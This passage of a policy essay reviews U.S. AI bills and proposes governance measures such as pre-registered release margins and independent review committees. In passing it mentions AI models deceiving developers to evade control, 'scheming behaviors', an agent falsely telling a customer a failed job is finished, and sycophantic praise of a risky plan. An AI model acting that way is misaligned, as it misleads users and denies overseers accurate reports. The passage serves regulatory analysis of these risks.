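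All three are mainly about dangerous models, and their sponsors have not proposed a standard for honesty towards users or for sycophancy. The July version of the FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The invented update in the worked assessment caused 15,000 additional serious cases a week among 500 million users, but these would not meet the definition because each came from a separate conversation. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated would allow the government to block a model only above similar thresholds, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

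Some laws and proposals partly cover deception by AI models. State laws treat a model's deception of its developer to evade control as a safety incident, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains, though a federal draft from June left this out. A U.S. Senate bill from 2025 listed "scheming behaviors" among the subjects for a federal testing programme to study. These provisions concern models that work against their developers, which an agent may never do even if it tells a customer that a failed job is finished.

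The SAFE KIDS Act, a separate bill on chatbots, is the nearest proposal to a rule on sycophancy. One of its sponsors said it should keep chatbots from "fostering unhealthy emotional dependence" in children, according to *Curtis, Schiff Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children from AI Chatbot Risks*, from the office of Sen. John Curtis. The bill would not help an adult whose chatbot praises a plan to quit work with no savings.

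The SAFE AI Act could affect honesty indirectly. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which might cover the loss of a stranger's records. Its regulator could perhaps also include truthful reporting in the safety standards. For now, though, the company would still decide whether to release a more capable but less honest model under any of these bills, unless the model was also dangerous in some larger way.

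### What a company could do without a law

A company could publish a one-page benefit-risk summary with every update, bringing together what OpenAI now spreads over several documents. For the invented update, the company would report the rise in completed tasks and in wrongful endorsements. It would say that nobody knows how many of those endorsements do serious harm, and that it will therefore use the update only for work. It would also state how many completed tasks it considers equal to one case of serious harm, so that readers who disagree with this weighting could still use the company's figures.

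The company should also fix its margins before it trains the model, and outsiders need a way to verify the date. The auditors that six companies have promised to hire could keep a copy of the margins and later report whether the released model met them. They should also receive the results for every candidate. A company could still change a margin after seeing the results, but it would have to announce and defend the change.

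The reviewers who apply the margins should not answer to the team that built the product. Large drug trials offer a precedent, since the sponsor often appoints an independent committee that sees the results while the trial is running and can recommend stopping it. Such a committee recommended halting the heart-rhythm drugs that turned out to kill heart attack survivors. Members are typically paid for their time, but their pay doesn't depend on the drug's success.

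An AI company's review committee could work the same way. It would report to the board and see the raw test results instead of the product team's summary, and its members would have no bonus or shares tied to a launch. For close decisions, the company could give the same results to two groups of reviewers and publish how closely the groups agreed.

The reviewers also need protection from dismissal. OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, and one of them believed it was because they had put safety ahead of the company's short-term interests (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). This is one side's account, and an outsider cannot judge it, but a reviewer who believes it may hesitate to recommend cancelling a launch. The board could require the company to get its consent before dismissing a reviewer, and could tell the outside auditor the reasons for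 any dismissal.

Managers could still overrule the committee, since they run the company. If they do, the company should publish the reviewers' objections and the managers' reply on the day of the release.
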